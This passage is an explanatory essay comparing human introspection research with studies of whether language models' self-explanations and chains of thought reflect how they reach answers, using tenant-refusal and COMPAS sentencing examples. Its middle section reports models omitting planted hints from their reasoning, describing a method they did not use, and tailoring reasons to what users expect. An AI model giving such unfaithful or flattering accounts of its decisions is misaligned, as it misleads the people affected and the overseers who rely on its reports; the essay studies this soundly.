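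About a third of the students agreed that the word pairs had probably affected them, once the experimenters suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that these students had noticed any effect. For each pair, they estimated how many students it had influenced by taking the number who gave the expected answer after learning the pair and subtracting the number who gave it without learning the pair. The number who reported an influence ranged from 0 to 244% of this estimate, so for some pairs nobody reported an influence that was there, and for at least one pair more students reported an influence than the pair had probably affected.

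People also cited things that had made no difference. The experimenters gave 152 students an episode from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving out the description had no detectable effect on how moving students found the episode, yet 86% of those who had read it said it added to the episode's impact.

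### Reasons that a stranger could have guessed

Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly lead someone to make it, rather than by remembering how they made it. For example, a finer knit sounds like a good reason to prefer a pair of stockings, but the pair's position on the table does not. If they are right, a stranger who knows only the basic facts should give the same explanations as the person who chose.

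Nisbett and Bellows tested this prediction by asking women to read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The files differed in whether they mentioned that the applicant was attractive, had superb academic results, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident. Some readers also expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each of the five factors had affected each rating. The experimenters worked out the real effects by comparing the average ratings of readers who had a given piece of information with those of readers who did not. Separate observers, who never saw the file, guessed how each factor would influence them.

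The results are correlations, which measure how closely two sets of numbers move together. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, 0 means no relation, and a negative figure means one set tends to fall as the other rises.

| Rating of the applicant | Readers' reports compared with real effects | Readers' reports compared with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable she was | −0.31 | 0.89 |
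| How sympathetic she would be to clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How intelligent she was | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The readers accurately reported what had affected their judgment of the applicant's intelligence, but not what had affected their other judgments. The observers' guesses about the intelligence judgment were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98 between the guesses and the real effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

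A decision subject has less reason to care where the officer's stated reasons came from, so long as they are accurate. Nisbett and Wilson are less pessimistic about accuracy than their reputation suggests. They expect people such as university admissions officers and car mechanics to describe their reasons accurately when a profession or workplace sets rules for which facts should count, especially if others keep checking that they follow those rules. Earlier researchers had asked clinical psychologists and stockbrokers how much weight they gave to each test score or financial indicator, then calculated the weights from their actual judgments. The stated and calculated weights differed seriously, but in almost every study they agreed at least to some extent. A letting officer with a firm rule on income should explain decisions accurately for the same reason, as should any colleague who knows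 the rule. An officer who has to judge whether an applicant "seems reliable" is more like the women who were rating sympathy and flexibility.

Nisbett and Wilson also list influences that people will tend to overlook, including the order in which things come, contrast with whatever came just before, tone of voice, and the absence of something, such as a friendly remark. They expect explanations to become more stereotyped as time passes. In a lettings office, for example, an ordinary file may look poor because it follows an excellent one, and an officer who has to explain the refusal a month later will probably say that the income was low.

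### What one person can know about a group effect

The psychologists Smith and Miller replied in 1978 that an effect on a group does not show that any particular member doesn't know his reasons. Suppose 100 students learn "ocean–moon" and 20 of them name Tide, when only 10 would have without the word pair. Ten students owe their answer to the pair, but nobody can tell which ten. A student who says he named Tide because his mother uses it may be right. The experimenters could see the effect only by comparing two groups, and each student was in only one.

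Smith and Miller also objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that some of their statistical tests were unsuitable. Smith and Miller reanalysed the data on the job applicant and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their reasons. They thought researchers should stop asking whether people have such access and find out under what conditions they have it.

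Nisbett and Wilson had already conceded part of this. They wrote that the factors they manipulated may often have been necessary but not sufficient for a response, so people could be right that something else mattered more. Some of the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The experimenters had also picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although they admitted that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports.

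The objection about groups is strong against the word pairs but weaker against the stockings. The four pairs of stockings were identical, so any shopper who praised the finer knit of the last pair was wrong about the stockings. She may still have described her experience accurately. Perhaps the last pair did look finer to her because it came last, and her account of her experience was wrong only about that cause.

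Nisbett and Wilson similarly distinguish the contents of the mind from the process that produces them. They accept that people know a great deal about their own attention, sensations and plans that no observer knows. People go wrong when they take this for knowledge of causes. An officer can truthfully report that she looked at the missed payment and that it worried her. Whether it changed her decision depends on what she would have done without it, and she has to infer that, much as an onlooker would.

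The timing of a person's report may also matter. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats the debate between Nisbett and Wilson and two other psychologists, Ericsson and Simon, as typical of how polarised opinion on introspection had become. Ericsson and Simon defended the reports people give when they think aloud during a task. A refusal letter differs from these reports because the officer writes it after deciding, for someone who wants to know why.

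### Defending a face one did not choose

A Swedish group developed a method, which they call choice blindness, for detecting when individuals wrongly explain their own choices. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) complained that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, yet no experimental programme had continued it. They offered choice blindness as a way to do so.

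Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) had introduced the method in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. An experimenter held up photographs of two women's faces and asked the participant to point to the more attractive one. He then laid the photographs face down, slid the chosen one across the table, and asked the participant to pick it up and explain the choice. On some trials, he had hidden a second card showing the other face behind each photograph. He slid that card over while his sleeve covered the one left behind, so the participant picked up the face he or she had rejected.

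The experiment involved 120 people, who each judged 15 pairs of faces, three of them with a swap. Some had two seconds to look at each pair, some five, and some as long as they liked. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Including everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed something raised the figure to no more than 26%. People with unlimited time noticed a somewhat higher share of the swaps, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that later interviews confirmed the effect was real, and that participants had not just been afraid to say that something odd was going on.

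Most people who missed a swap explained a choice they had never made. Three raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found them as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of genuine choices. Some reasons could not have been true, as when a participant who had picked a blonde woman said he chose her for her dark hair. Other participants gave their original reason despite the swap, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said he had chosen her because she smiled.

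Johansson and colleagues point out that the classic experiments could show a gap between people's choices and their stated reasons only across a whole group. Their own method shows it in one person at a time, so Smith and Miller's objection does not apply to it. A man who explains his choice by citing the dark hair of a woman he did not choose is wrong about his own reasons.

It is harder to say what follows for ordinary explanations. Confabulated explanations can resemble truthful ones without being common, so the similarity between the two sets does not establish the "radical reading" that Johansson and colleagues mention, on which confabulation is normal and truthful reports are what need proof. The experimenter had misled the participants about which face they had picked, so they were reasoning from a false belief. A letting officer is seldom wrong about which applicant she refused. She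 usually also has more to go on than a two-second impression of a stranger's face, and she may have noted her reasons before deciding, which the participants had not.

The experiment gives the applicant one good reason for caution. She cannot tell whether an explanation is true from how confident or detailed it is, and a refusal letter contains little else she can judge by.

### Comparing stated weights with actual weights

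Neither experiment measures how often people are right when nobody is tricking them. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. In one task, each participant made 100 choices between two imaginary homes to rent, which differed in nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then stated how much weight they had given each attribute.

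The researchers then recovered the real weights from the choices. In the simplest version of their model, a home's value to a person is a weighted sum of the nine attributes, like the score in the tenancy model, and the person tends to choose the home with the higher value. If someone repeatedly gives up space to avoid traffic, a large weight on traffic and a small one on size fit their choices best. A computer can search for the nine weights that best fit all 100 choices.

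People do not always weigh every attribute, so Morris and colleagues also fitted models of common shortcuts, such as looking only at the most important one. The full weighted sum best described only 40% of participants. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone used it, and Morris and colleagues think this probably distorted those researchers' conclusions about how much people knew about their own choices.

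The correlation between each person's nine stated weights and nine recovered weights averaged 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another that gave everyone a different set of choices. It averaged 0.57 in a third study, where people chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. On a scale from −1 to 1, the stated and recovered weights differed on average by 0.13, 0.12 and 0.21 in the three studies.

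Part of this accuracy was easy to achieve, because around half the participants in the studies of homes had used only one attribute and could get a perfect score by naming it. Without such participants, the averages fell to 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and to 0.52 for films, which is still far better than chance. People had more trouble describing how they had combined the attributes. Morris and colleagues report that between a third and a half of participants identified their method completely correctly, two to three times as many as would have by guessing.

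The researchers also ran a stricter version of the test that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed. Observers saw every choice a participant made and earned money for working out the participant's weights and method. The participants were still more accurate about themselves than the observers were, which is evidence that they had some introspective knowledge of how they chose. Decision scientists asked to predict the results had expected people to know much less about their own weights.

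These findings are consistent with the stockings experiment. Morris and colleagues varied nine listed attributes and asked only about those. Neither their questions nor their model covered the order in which the homes appeared, so a participant could report every weight correctly without noticing that the order had influenced them. Likewise, a letting officer may know that she cares more about income than about years in a job but not that an applicant's accent affects her, and the applicant is much more likely to complain about the effect of the accent.

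People may also know less about choices they seldom make. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, calculated how often parents would have chosen a different school if they had followed the weights they stated instead of the weights implied by their choices. This happened in 464 of 2,828 choices, or about 16%. The implied weights also had an average correlation of only 0.39 with another measure of how important each attribute was. This figure is not directly comparable with the 0.80 for homes, because it compares different parents on the same attribute, while Morris and colleagues compared different attributes within the same person. Still, the researchers took it as a sign that parents were choosing partly on different grounds than they thought.

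On this evidence, Zerilli and colleagues are right that people can be sincerely wrong about their motives, but the experiments do not show that people generally have no idea why they decide as they do. People tend to explain their decisions accurately when the relevant facts are few, visible and labelled, and inaccurately when something they would never think to mention has influenced them.

### Whether giving a reason makes it true

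Peters (2022) argues in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that the debate about confabulation overlooks what people do after giving a reason. A recruiter who says she rejected someone for lack of relevant experience also commits herself to that standard. If she hires an equally inexperienced person the next day, her colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency rather than conclude that experience matters to her only sometimes. People learn from childhood to avoid such criticism by acting as they said they would. Philosophers call this *mindshaping*, because what people say about their own minds helps to shape them.

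A stated reason can therefore start out false and become true. Suppose the recruiter rejected the applicant because his photograph irritated her, but blamed his lack of experience. Having given that reason, she now looks for experience in every application, and it becomes one of the factors in her decisions. An observer who relied on her stated reason would predict her later decisions more and more accurately.

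Peters contrasts this with a post hoc explanation of a model. Reversing Zerilli's example, he imagines a risk model that relies on ethnicity and an explanation that cites age. The explanation doesn't influence the model, which will keep using ethnicity until a programmer notices the error. Peters infers that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than machine decisions, though he knows of no study comparing how well the two kinds of explanation predict.

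His evidence comes from two later experiments on choice blindness. *From Change Blindness to Choice Blindness*, by Johansson, Hall and Sikström, describes one in which participants again chose between pictures that the experimenters sometimes switched. According to Peters, people who saw the same two faces again kept choosing the one they had given reasons for, although they had originally preferred the other. In the second experiment, Strandberg and colleagues asked people to rate a policy statement and then misled some of them into thinking they had endorsed the opposite view. Many did not notice and defended a view they had never expressed. A week later, their opinions still differed from their original ones, especially if they had given reasons for the new view.

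These results show that a choice can last after a person has defended it. But Peters's argument also requires people to follow their stated reasons when they make new choices. If a man says he chose a woman for her dark hair, the test is whether he prefers dark hair in the next ten pairs of faces. Choosing the same face again is weak evidence of that, since he may just remember which one he supposedly liked. The recruiter will also be judging new applicants, so it matters whether she applies her stated reason to them.

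Peters also argues that people must be fairly reliable about their reasons, because otherwise others would constantly accuse them of inconsistency, and such accusations are rare. This argument is strongest where colleagues can compare many decisions, as he says they often can in medicine and in the courts. A rejected tenant sees only her own letter and can't know whether the officer accepted someone with the same income the day before, so complaints may be rare only because people can't see the inconsistency. Nisbett and Wilson describe a similar lack of feedback in private life. An insomniac who blames stress can always find some, and if he sleeps well during a very stressful week, he can say that he was exhausted.

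Peters also argues that an experienced doctor's hunch can rest on good reasons she has forgotten. The doctor may be sure of a diagnosis without being able to say why, because reasoning she once did slowly and consciously has become automatic. A model has no such history, since it learned its correlations directly from the data. Peters accepts that people absorb prejudices in the same way. A patient would therefore need to know how the doctor acquired her hunch before trusting it on this ground, which the doctor herself no longer remembers.

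The main difficulty for Peters is that the applicant is asking about a past decision, and he says himself that a commitment affects only what a person does from then on. Suppose the officer turned the applicant down because of the applicant's accent but sincerely blamed the missed payment. For the next year, she refuses everyone with a missed payment and ignores accents. Her explanation has become an excellent guide to her decisions, but it is still false about the first one. Similarly, the participants in the experiment with the faces became consistent by giving up the preference on which they had originally acted.

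This consistency can make the original mistake harder to discover. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which Goethals and Reckman recorded high-school students' opinions on busing children to integrate schools racially. They then put the students into discussion groups, where a well-prepared fellow student working for the experimenters argued against the view the others shared. Most of those who had favoured busing turned against it. When the experimenters asked them to recall their earlier opinions, and warned them that they would check, these students remembered having been against it all along. An officer who has spent a year living up to her stated reason may be just as certain that it was her reason from the start. If the applicant appeals, the officer's memory and her record of refusals will both agree with the letter, but neither will be evidence of why she refused this applicant.

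## Language models asked to explain their own answers

In most of the debate about parity, the machine was a network that produced a score, and a separate program such as LIME worked out the reasons. A language model can supply both. It is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to continue a passage, and people can question it in ordinary words. Suppose a third housing association gives the applicant's papers to a language model, which answers that the association should refuse her. When the staff ask why, the model writes that her income is low for the rent and that she missed a loan payment. The letting officer told her almost exactly the same on the telephone, and she has the same reason to wonder whether the model's explanation is true.

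Researchers call a language model's explanation of its own answer a self-explanation. Many models also write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that comes before the answer. A self-explanation does not fit the usual definition of a post hoc explanation, because the network that made the decision also writes the reasons. But the network writes them by continuing a text that already contains the papers, the question and the answer, and someone who had no part in the decision could read the same text and write equally plausible reasons.

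*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-explanations are highly plausible, but that it is doubtful whether they reflect how the model reached its answer. On its account, a model produces its reasons in the same way as any other text and has no access to the process that led to its answer. Asking for reasons can also change the answer, and models tend to agree with their users, so they may supply the reasons a user expects. Several recent experiments, however, suggest that models have some access to their own processes. The warning about plausibility has better support. The paper cites studies in which people often found self-explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong.

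### Planting a hint

The best-known test of self-explanations works like the experiments with stockings and word pairs. Researchers add something to a question that ought not to matter, check whether it changes the model's answer, and see whether the explanation mentions it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) showed that a planted cue could bias a model's reasoning without appearing in it. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, later tested reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reported that these models also leave out some of the influences on their answers.

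*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) uses exam questions for a related purpose, and they show how the test works. The model answers a multiple-choice question twice, once as written and once with "Hint: A" added. If it answers B without the hint and A with it, the hint probably changed its answer. In that case, an explanation that gives only reasons from the subject matter for choosing A leaves out the hint's influence.

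An experimenter can put both versions to the same model, which nobody can do with a shopper. Smith and Miller's objection, that an effect on a group reveals nothing about any particular member, is therefore much weaker here. It still applies to some extent because a model can give different answers to the same question. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that tiny changes in wording, such as removing a comma, can alter the output. A single switch from B to A may be chance, so the experimenter has to repeat the question before attributing the switch to the hint.

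These tests usually record whether a model mentions the hint unprompted. That is a loose test for false explanations, because someone who leaves out an influence may still be able to describe it when asked. Nisbett and Wilson did ask their shoppers directly about position. Guo and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, a small model, how its answer would change if the hint were removed. After seeing a few examples, the model gave a fully correct reply in only 14% to 18% of cases, on this test and two others.

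The test is becoming less useful because newer models follow planted hints less often, which leaves researchers fewer cases to examine. In its 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic wrote that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". A model that ignores hints is more reliable, but it may be no better at describing what drives its answers.

### Predicting the next answer

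*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do with a similar case. Zerilli had proposed much the same test for explanations of machine decisions.

In one task used by Mayne and colleagues, a model reads a short description of a patient, decides whether he has heart disease and explains its answer. An observer then sees a second patient, whose record differs from the first in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol, and predicts the model's answer, once without the explanation and once with it. If the explanation correctly shows how much age counted, the prediction made with it should be better. Mayne and colleagues took both patients from real medical records, because invented variations can produce people who could not exist. They used 1,000 pairs from each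 of seven datasets, which covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, staff who leave their jobs, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Five language models served as observers.

Observers could often guess the answer without any explanation, so the researchers measured how much of the remaining gap the explanation closed:

share of gap closed = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

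For example, if observers were right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the explanations would have closed 30% of the gap to perfect prediction (9 of 30 percentage points). A result of 100% would mean that observers predicted perfectly with the explanations, and a negative result would mean that the explanations made their predictions less accurate.

Explanations from all 18 models that Mayne and colleagues tested raised accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, which closed between 11% and 37% of the gap. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the strongest at the time. In one family of open models, the larger ones gave better explanations, but the researchers found no clear trend with size among the commercial models.

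In the researchers' breakdown, explanations misled every observer in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and in 6% to 9% for the commercial ones. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and explained that, with equal numbers on each side, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. An observer who trusted that explanation would have expected it to go straight on again when the researchers swapped the men and the women, but it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

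The wider results give only weak support for the idea, suggested by this example, that models' explanations hide embarrassing influences behind respectable ones. In the income task, explanations were more likely to mislead when the second person differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. Models mainly had trouble describing how they used the facts most relevant to the task. But explanations were worst overall for moral dilemmas, where they closed only 6% of the gap, compared with 43% for diabetes.

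Nisbett and Wilson would have asked whether an outsider could have written equally useful explanations. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The GPT-5 models' own explanations closed 35.9% of the gap, and the substitutes closed 31.7%. That difference of 4.2 percentage points was the largest for any family, and the smallest was 1.7. A model's explanation therefore includes something about the model that an outsider's does not, but most of the benefit comes from reasons an outsider could also have given.

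Randomness accounts for part of the remaining gap. For one open model, even an observer who knew its most common answer to every question would have closed only 78% of the gap, because the model did not always give that answer. The model's explanations closed 36%. The task was also favourable, since each file contained a few labelled facts and the model only had to answer yes or no. People describe their own decisions best under similar conditions.

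### A correct sum and a false account of it

An explanation can correctly predict every answer a model gives and still misdescribe how the model produced them. Anthropic reported in 2025 that one of its models, when asked how it had added two numbers, described the method taught in school, although it had computed the sum another way. For 47 + 38, the school method is to add 7 and 8, write down the 5 and carry the 1. An observer who believed the model's explanation would correctly predict that it would answer 85.

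This explanation would look excellent in the test that Mayne and colleagues devised. It is also a good justification, because the schoolbook method does show that 85 is right. However, it is wrong about how the network produced the answer, and the researchers could discover that only by examining the network's internal states. People make the same kind of mistake. A shop assistant who adds 50 to 38 and takes off 3 may well describe carrying the 1 if a customer asks how addition works.

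The mistake is harmless in arithmetic, where both methods give the same number. In a lettings office, two methods can agree on hundreds of files and then differ on one. If the third association's model cites missed payments but relies on the postcode, an observer who tests it only on ordinary files will not notice.

### Macbeth buys a flat

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave language models a test much like the one in which people chose between homes and then stated how much weight they had given each attribute. Adam Morris, who led the human study, co-wrote the paper.

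The researchers first gave the models preferences that no one could guess from common sense. They made up choices for 100 characters, such as Macbeth, who was buying a flat. Each flat had five attributes, including floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They used the weights to work out which of two flats he would prefer. They then trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, on 50 choices by each character, without including the weights in the training examples.

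After training, the models chose between new pairs, and the researchers recovered the weights that best fitted those choices. These were close to the planted weights, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model to imagine being Macbeth choosing between two flats and to state how heavily it weighed each attribute. The stated weights had a correlation of 0.54 with the recovered ones for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Versions of the models without the training produced correlations near zero, so general knowledge about buyers could not explain the result. The models also could not have worked out the weights by looking back at their choices, because those choices were in other conversations.

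Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report their weights more accurately by showing them the correct weights for half of the characters, and tested them on the other half. They also tested the models on 100 new characters for whom they had planted no preferences, so each model chose based on its own assumptions about what a character such as Jean Valjean would like for breakfast.

| Model and preferences | Correlation before training on reports | Correlation after training on reports |
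|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, planted | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o mini, planted | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o, its own | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o mini, its own | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The improvement with the new characters matters most because it shows that the models had learned to do more than repeat planted numbers. But they may have learned only to report weights, since Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the training helps with other kinds of explanation.

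They suggest that the trained models are about as accurate as people, for whom they give 0.80 as the best figure. The comparison is rough, because Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation over nine attributes for each person and averaged the results, while the figures for the models pool the attributes of all the characters. The people could also remember their choices, many only had to name a single attribute, and none had been trained to report their weights. Without such training, the models scored 0.46 and 0.40 on their own preferences, well below the averages for people choosing homes and somewhat below the average for people choosing films. Both models date from 2024, and later ones may do better.

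### Reports that are right by accident

A report can be accurate without coming from the decision it describes. Suppose the letting officer recites the association's policy of putting income first, and she also happens to put income first out of habit. Her answer is correct, but she would have given it even if her habit had been different. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) therefore uses the word *introspection* only for reports that are accurate and arise from the process they describe. The word need not imply consciousness. In the earlier study, Plunkett and colleagues used it for accurate information that must come from access to one's own internal operations.

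Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with the imaginary characters on Qwen3, a family of open models of different sizes. The training examples contained only choices, with no reports. All of the models learned to make the right choices, but only the largest, with 32 billion weights, also learned to describe its new preferences accurately. After 1,000 training steps, that model's choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the planted preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

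An organisation that tested the model after 1,000 steps would have found that it made good decisions and might have assumed that it could also explain them. Some mid-sized models did even worse, giving reports that correlated negatively with their choices. The researchers cannot explain why.

The network passes each text through a stack of 64 layers. To find out what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues removed the effects of training from one layer after another. In the version that reported accurately, the learned preferences lay five or six layers earlier than in the other version. The researchers suspect that this put the preferences where the parts of the network that turn information into words could use them. They tested the idea on a smaller, 40-layer model that had failed to report accurately. Its reports improved markedly when they allowed training to change only the first 10, 15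 or 20 layers.

If a model's report arises from its decision process, the same parts of the network should matter for both. Atkinson and colleagues compared 32 pairs of models that made equally good choices, but only one model in each pair reported accurately. For each model, they estimated how much every trained part contributed to choosing and to reporting, then scored how similar the two patterns were, with 1 meaning an exact match. The accurate models averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how well the model did the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to reach a given level of performance.

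This is good evidence that some accurate reports are not lucky guesses. It cannot yet be used to test a particular model, because the two groups' scores overlap. Atkinson and colleagues also warn that a low score is weak evidence against a model, and that an accurate model with a low score may be producing correct reports in an unrelated way. Their models had learned simple preferences over five attributes, whereas a tenancy file can influence a decision in ways that no five weights would capture.

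Experiments on a different kind of self-report are less encouraging. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) asked four leading models of late 2025 to submit data to a system that rejected every submission for a new reason. At each step, the models rated their own strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). They could also use a tool that was described as resetting their "internal processing state" but had no effect on the task. After they used it, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points, with the smallest drop for GPT-5.1 (0.38) and the largest for Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.52). A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect on every model's ratings.

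The tool's description mattered more than the message it returned. In another version, Szeider told the models to treat the soothing language as cosmetic and rate only their progress, but the effect persisted in two of the four models. No model completed the task in any of the 200 runs.

The ratings were clearly a poor guide to how the task was going. It is harder to show that they were false, because nobody knows what internal state a rating of 5 ought to describe. Szeider allows that the wording may have changed some real state that the models were tracking. Similarly, a patient who feels less pain after taking a sugar pill is not giving a false report. The models were also rating themselves, not explaining a decision, so the result does not show that a model's reasons for refusing a tenant would change in the same way. The result is still grounds for the third association to check whether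 its model gives the same reasons when staff phrase the question differently.

### When explaining changes the next decision

Peters argued that people go on to act in line with the reasons they give, whereas an explanation of a model has no effect on the model. He had in mind explanation tools that are separate from the model. The contrast is weaker for language models, because a language model's explanation becomes part of its input for the rest of the conversation and can affect its next answer. That effect normally ends with the conversation, while an officer may feel bound by her stated reason for years.

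Training a model to explain its answers can lastingly change the answers themselves. Guo and colleagues recorded how Qwen3-8B answered exam questions with and without a hint, and used the results to write correct explanations, such as a statement that the answer would change to B without the hint. They then trained the model to produce these explanations. Although the training included no examples of how to answer the exam questions, by the end the model's answers matched the original model's, both with and without the hint, on only about 54% of questions.

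Peters's premise is false for this model, because learning to explain its decisions changed them. But unlike the decisions of Peters's recruiter, the model's decisions did not change to fit its explanations, which still described the old answers better than the new ones.

Guo and colleagues got a better result when they added a penalty that kept the model's answers close to the original ones. About 86% of the answers then stayed the same during training. The explanations matched the model's current behaviour in 88% of cases and its original behaviour in about 79%, even though every training example had described the original behaviour. Where the two differed, the explanation matched the current behaviour 79% of the time. The same pattern appeared in tests of whether models flatter users and whether they refuse requests.

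The researchers tried several ways to break this connection. In one, they taught the model new answers to nonsense questions in an invented vocabulary, but not how to explain them. The model then correctly described the effect of the hint in 90.5% of cases. In another, they took all the training explanations from a different company's model. The correct explanation for that model's behaviour was the same as for Qwen's in only 53% of cases. The accuracy of Qwen's explanations fell to 69%, but they still fitted its own behaviour better than they fitted the other model's.

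On Peters's account, people adjust their decisions to fit the explanations they give. The models in these experiments instead learn to describe how they already behave, so his contrast between people and machines holds in a narrower form. The models' pattern is more useful to someone asking about a past decision, because an explanation based on existing behaviour may come closer to what counted against the applicant.

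An important limit of the method is that the researchers had to know in advance what might influence the model. They planted the hint, removed it and trained the model to describe the difference. Researchers cannot prepare such examples for an influence they have not thought of, such as an unusual phrase in a previous landlord's reference. Guo and colleagues also trained each model on a single kind of task and do not know whether broader training would work as well. Their account of the effect does not explain some of their results.

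### The missing comparison

In 2022, Peters knew of no study that had compared how well human and machine explanations predict decisions, and nobody seems to have done one since. Mayne and colleagues tested only models. Plunkett and colleagues compared their figures for models with figures for people, but the two groups did different tasks. As of October 2026, there is evidence that both people and language models can describe some of their decisions much better than chance, and that both can give convincing but wrong accounts. The evidence does not show which of them gives such accounts more often. AI companies have released stronger models since these experiments, but models that make better decisions do not necessarily explain them better.

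The measure used by Mayne and colleagues would also work for people, because the observer needs only decisions and explanations. Language models and letting officers could judge the same 200 files and give reasons for each decision. Observers who did not know which reasons came from a person could then predict the decisions on similar files, with and without the reasons. The researchers would have to mix the similar files with others, so that an officer did not recognise the earlier case and repeat her decision to be consistent. They would also have to find out how often officers and models contradict themselves on identical files, because an explanation cannot help observers predict a random decision.

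In the meantime, if the third association's letter gives the missed payment as the reason for refusing the applicant, the staff can rerun her file without it, as the second association could with its scoring model. Because a language model's answers vary, they have to run the file several times with the missed payment and several times without it, starting a new conversation each time so that the model does not read its earlier answers. If the model refuses her in nine runs out of ten with the missed payment and in two out of ten without it, the letter was right that the payment counted. If it refuses her nine times out of ten either way, she has good grounds to ask for the real reason. She cannot run this check herself unless the association gives her access to the model and to the exact instructions it received with her file.

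## Bail and sentencing: the judge and the risk score

In some American criminal courts, judges see a computer-generated risk score before they decide what to do with a defendant. The defendant may want to know how the program arrived at the score and how the judge arrived at the decision. Eric Loomis challenged both in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin Supreme Court case about a program called COMPAS.

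### The score in Loomis's file

Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to two lesser charges, fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Under the plea agreement, prosecutors dropped the shooting charges, but the judge could still consider them when choosing the sentence.

The judge ordered a background report, which included a COMPAS assessment. The company Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place, supervise and treat offenders. The program uses the offender's criminal file and an interview to score three risks from 1 to 10: reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. Loomis scored as high-risk on all three.

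The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor told the judge to use them for the sentence anyway. The judge then ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment. He imposed consecutive sentences totaling six years in confinement and five under supervision.

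### A secret formula

Loomis could check part of the assessment. It listed the answers to 21 questions about his record, such as 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. But Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs the answers. If the true number of arrests had been 11, Loomis could have proved the mistake, but he could not have found out whether it had raised his score.

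Because of the secrecy, the judges also lacked basic facts about COMPAS. Both sides agreed that it took sex into account but disagreed about how. Loomis argued that it treated being male as a risk factor. The state replied that the program assessed men and women in the same way and then compared each offender with others of the same sex. An expert witness for Loomis testified that a sentencing court did not know whether COMPAS compared a defendant with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS works and had received few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the program's history and accuracy, but her colleagues refused the offer.

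None of these difficulties came from deep learning. According to *Psychological AI*, COMPAS uses more than 130 undisclosed variables, and outsiders do not know whether it combines them in a simple weighted sum or in a more complicated way. A secret formula with three factors, like the one in the tenancy example, would have left Loomis in the same position. The program may also be too complex for a defendant to follow, but nobody in the case learned enough about it to tell.

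A simple formula that a defendant could check by hand might have been enough. Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which a model using four facts about each offender (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) performed as well as COMPAS.

### What the court decided

Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS violated his right to due process because he could not check that the information behind his sentence was accurate, the score described a group and not him, and it took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It pointed out that Loomis could verify the 21 answers and use other evidence to argue that the scores were wrong, and that he and the judge had seen the same document. It also found that taking sex into account makes the scores more accurate.

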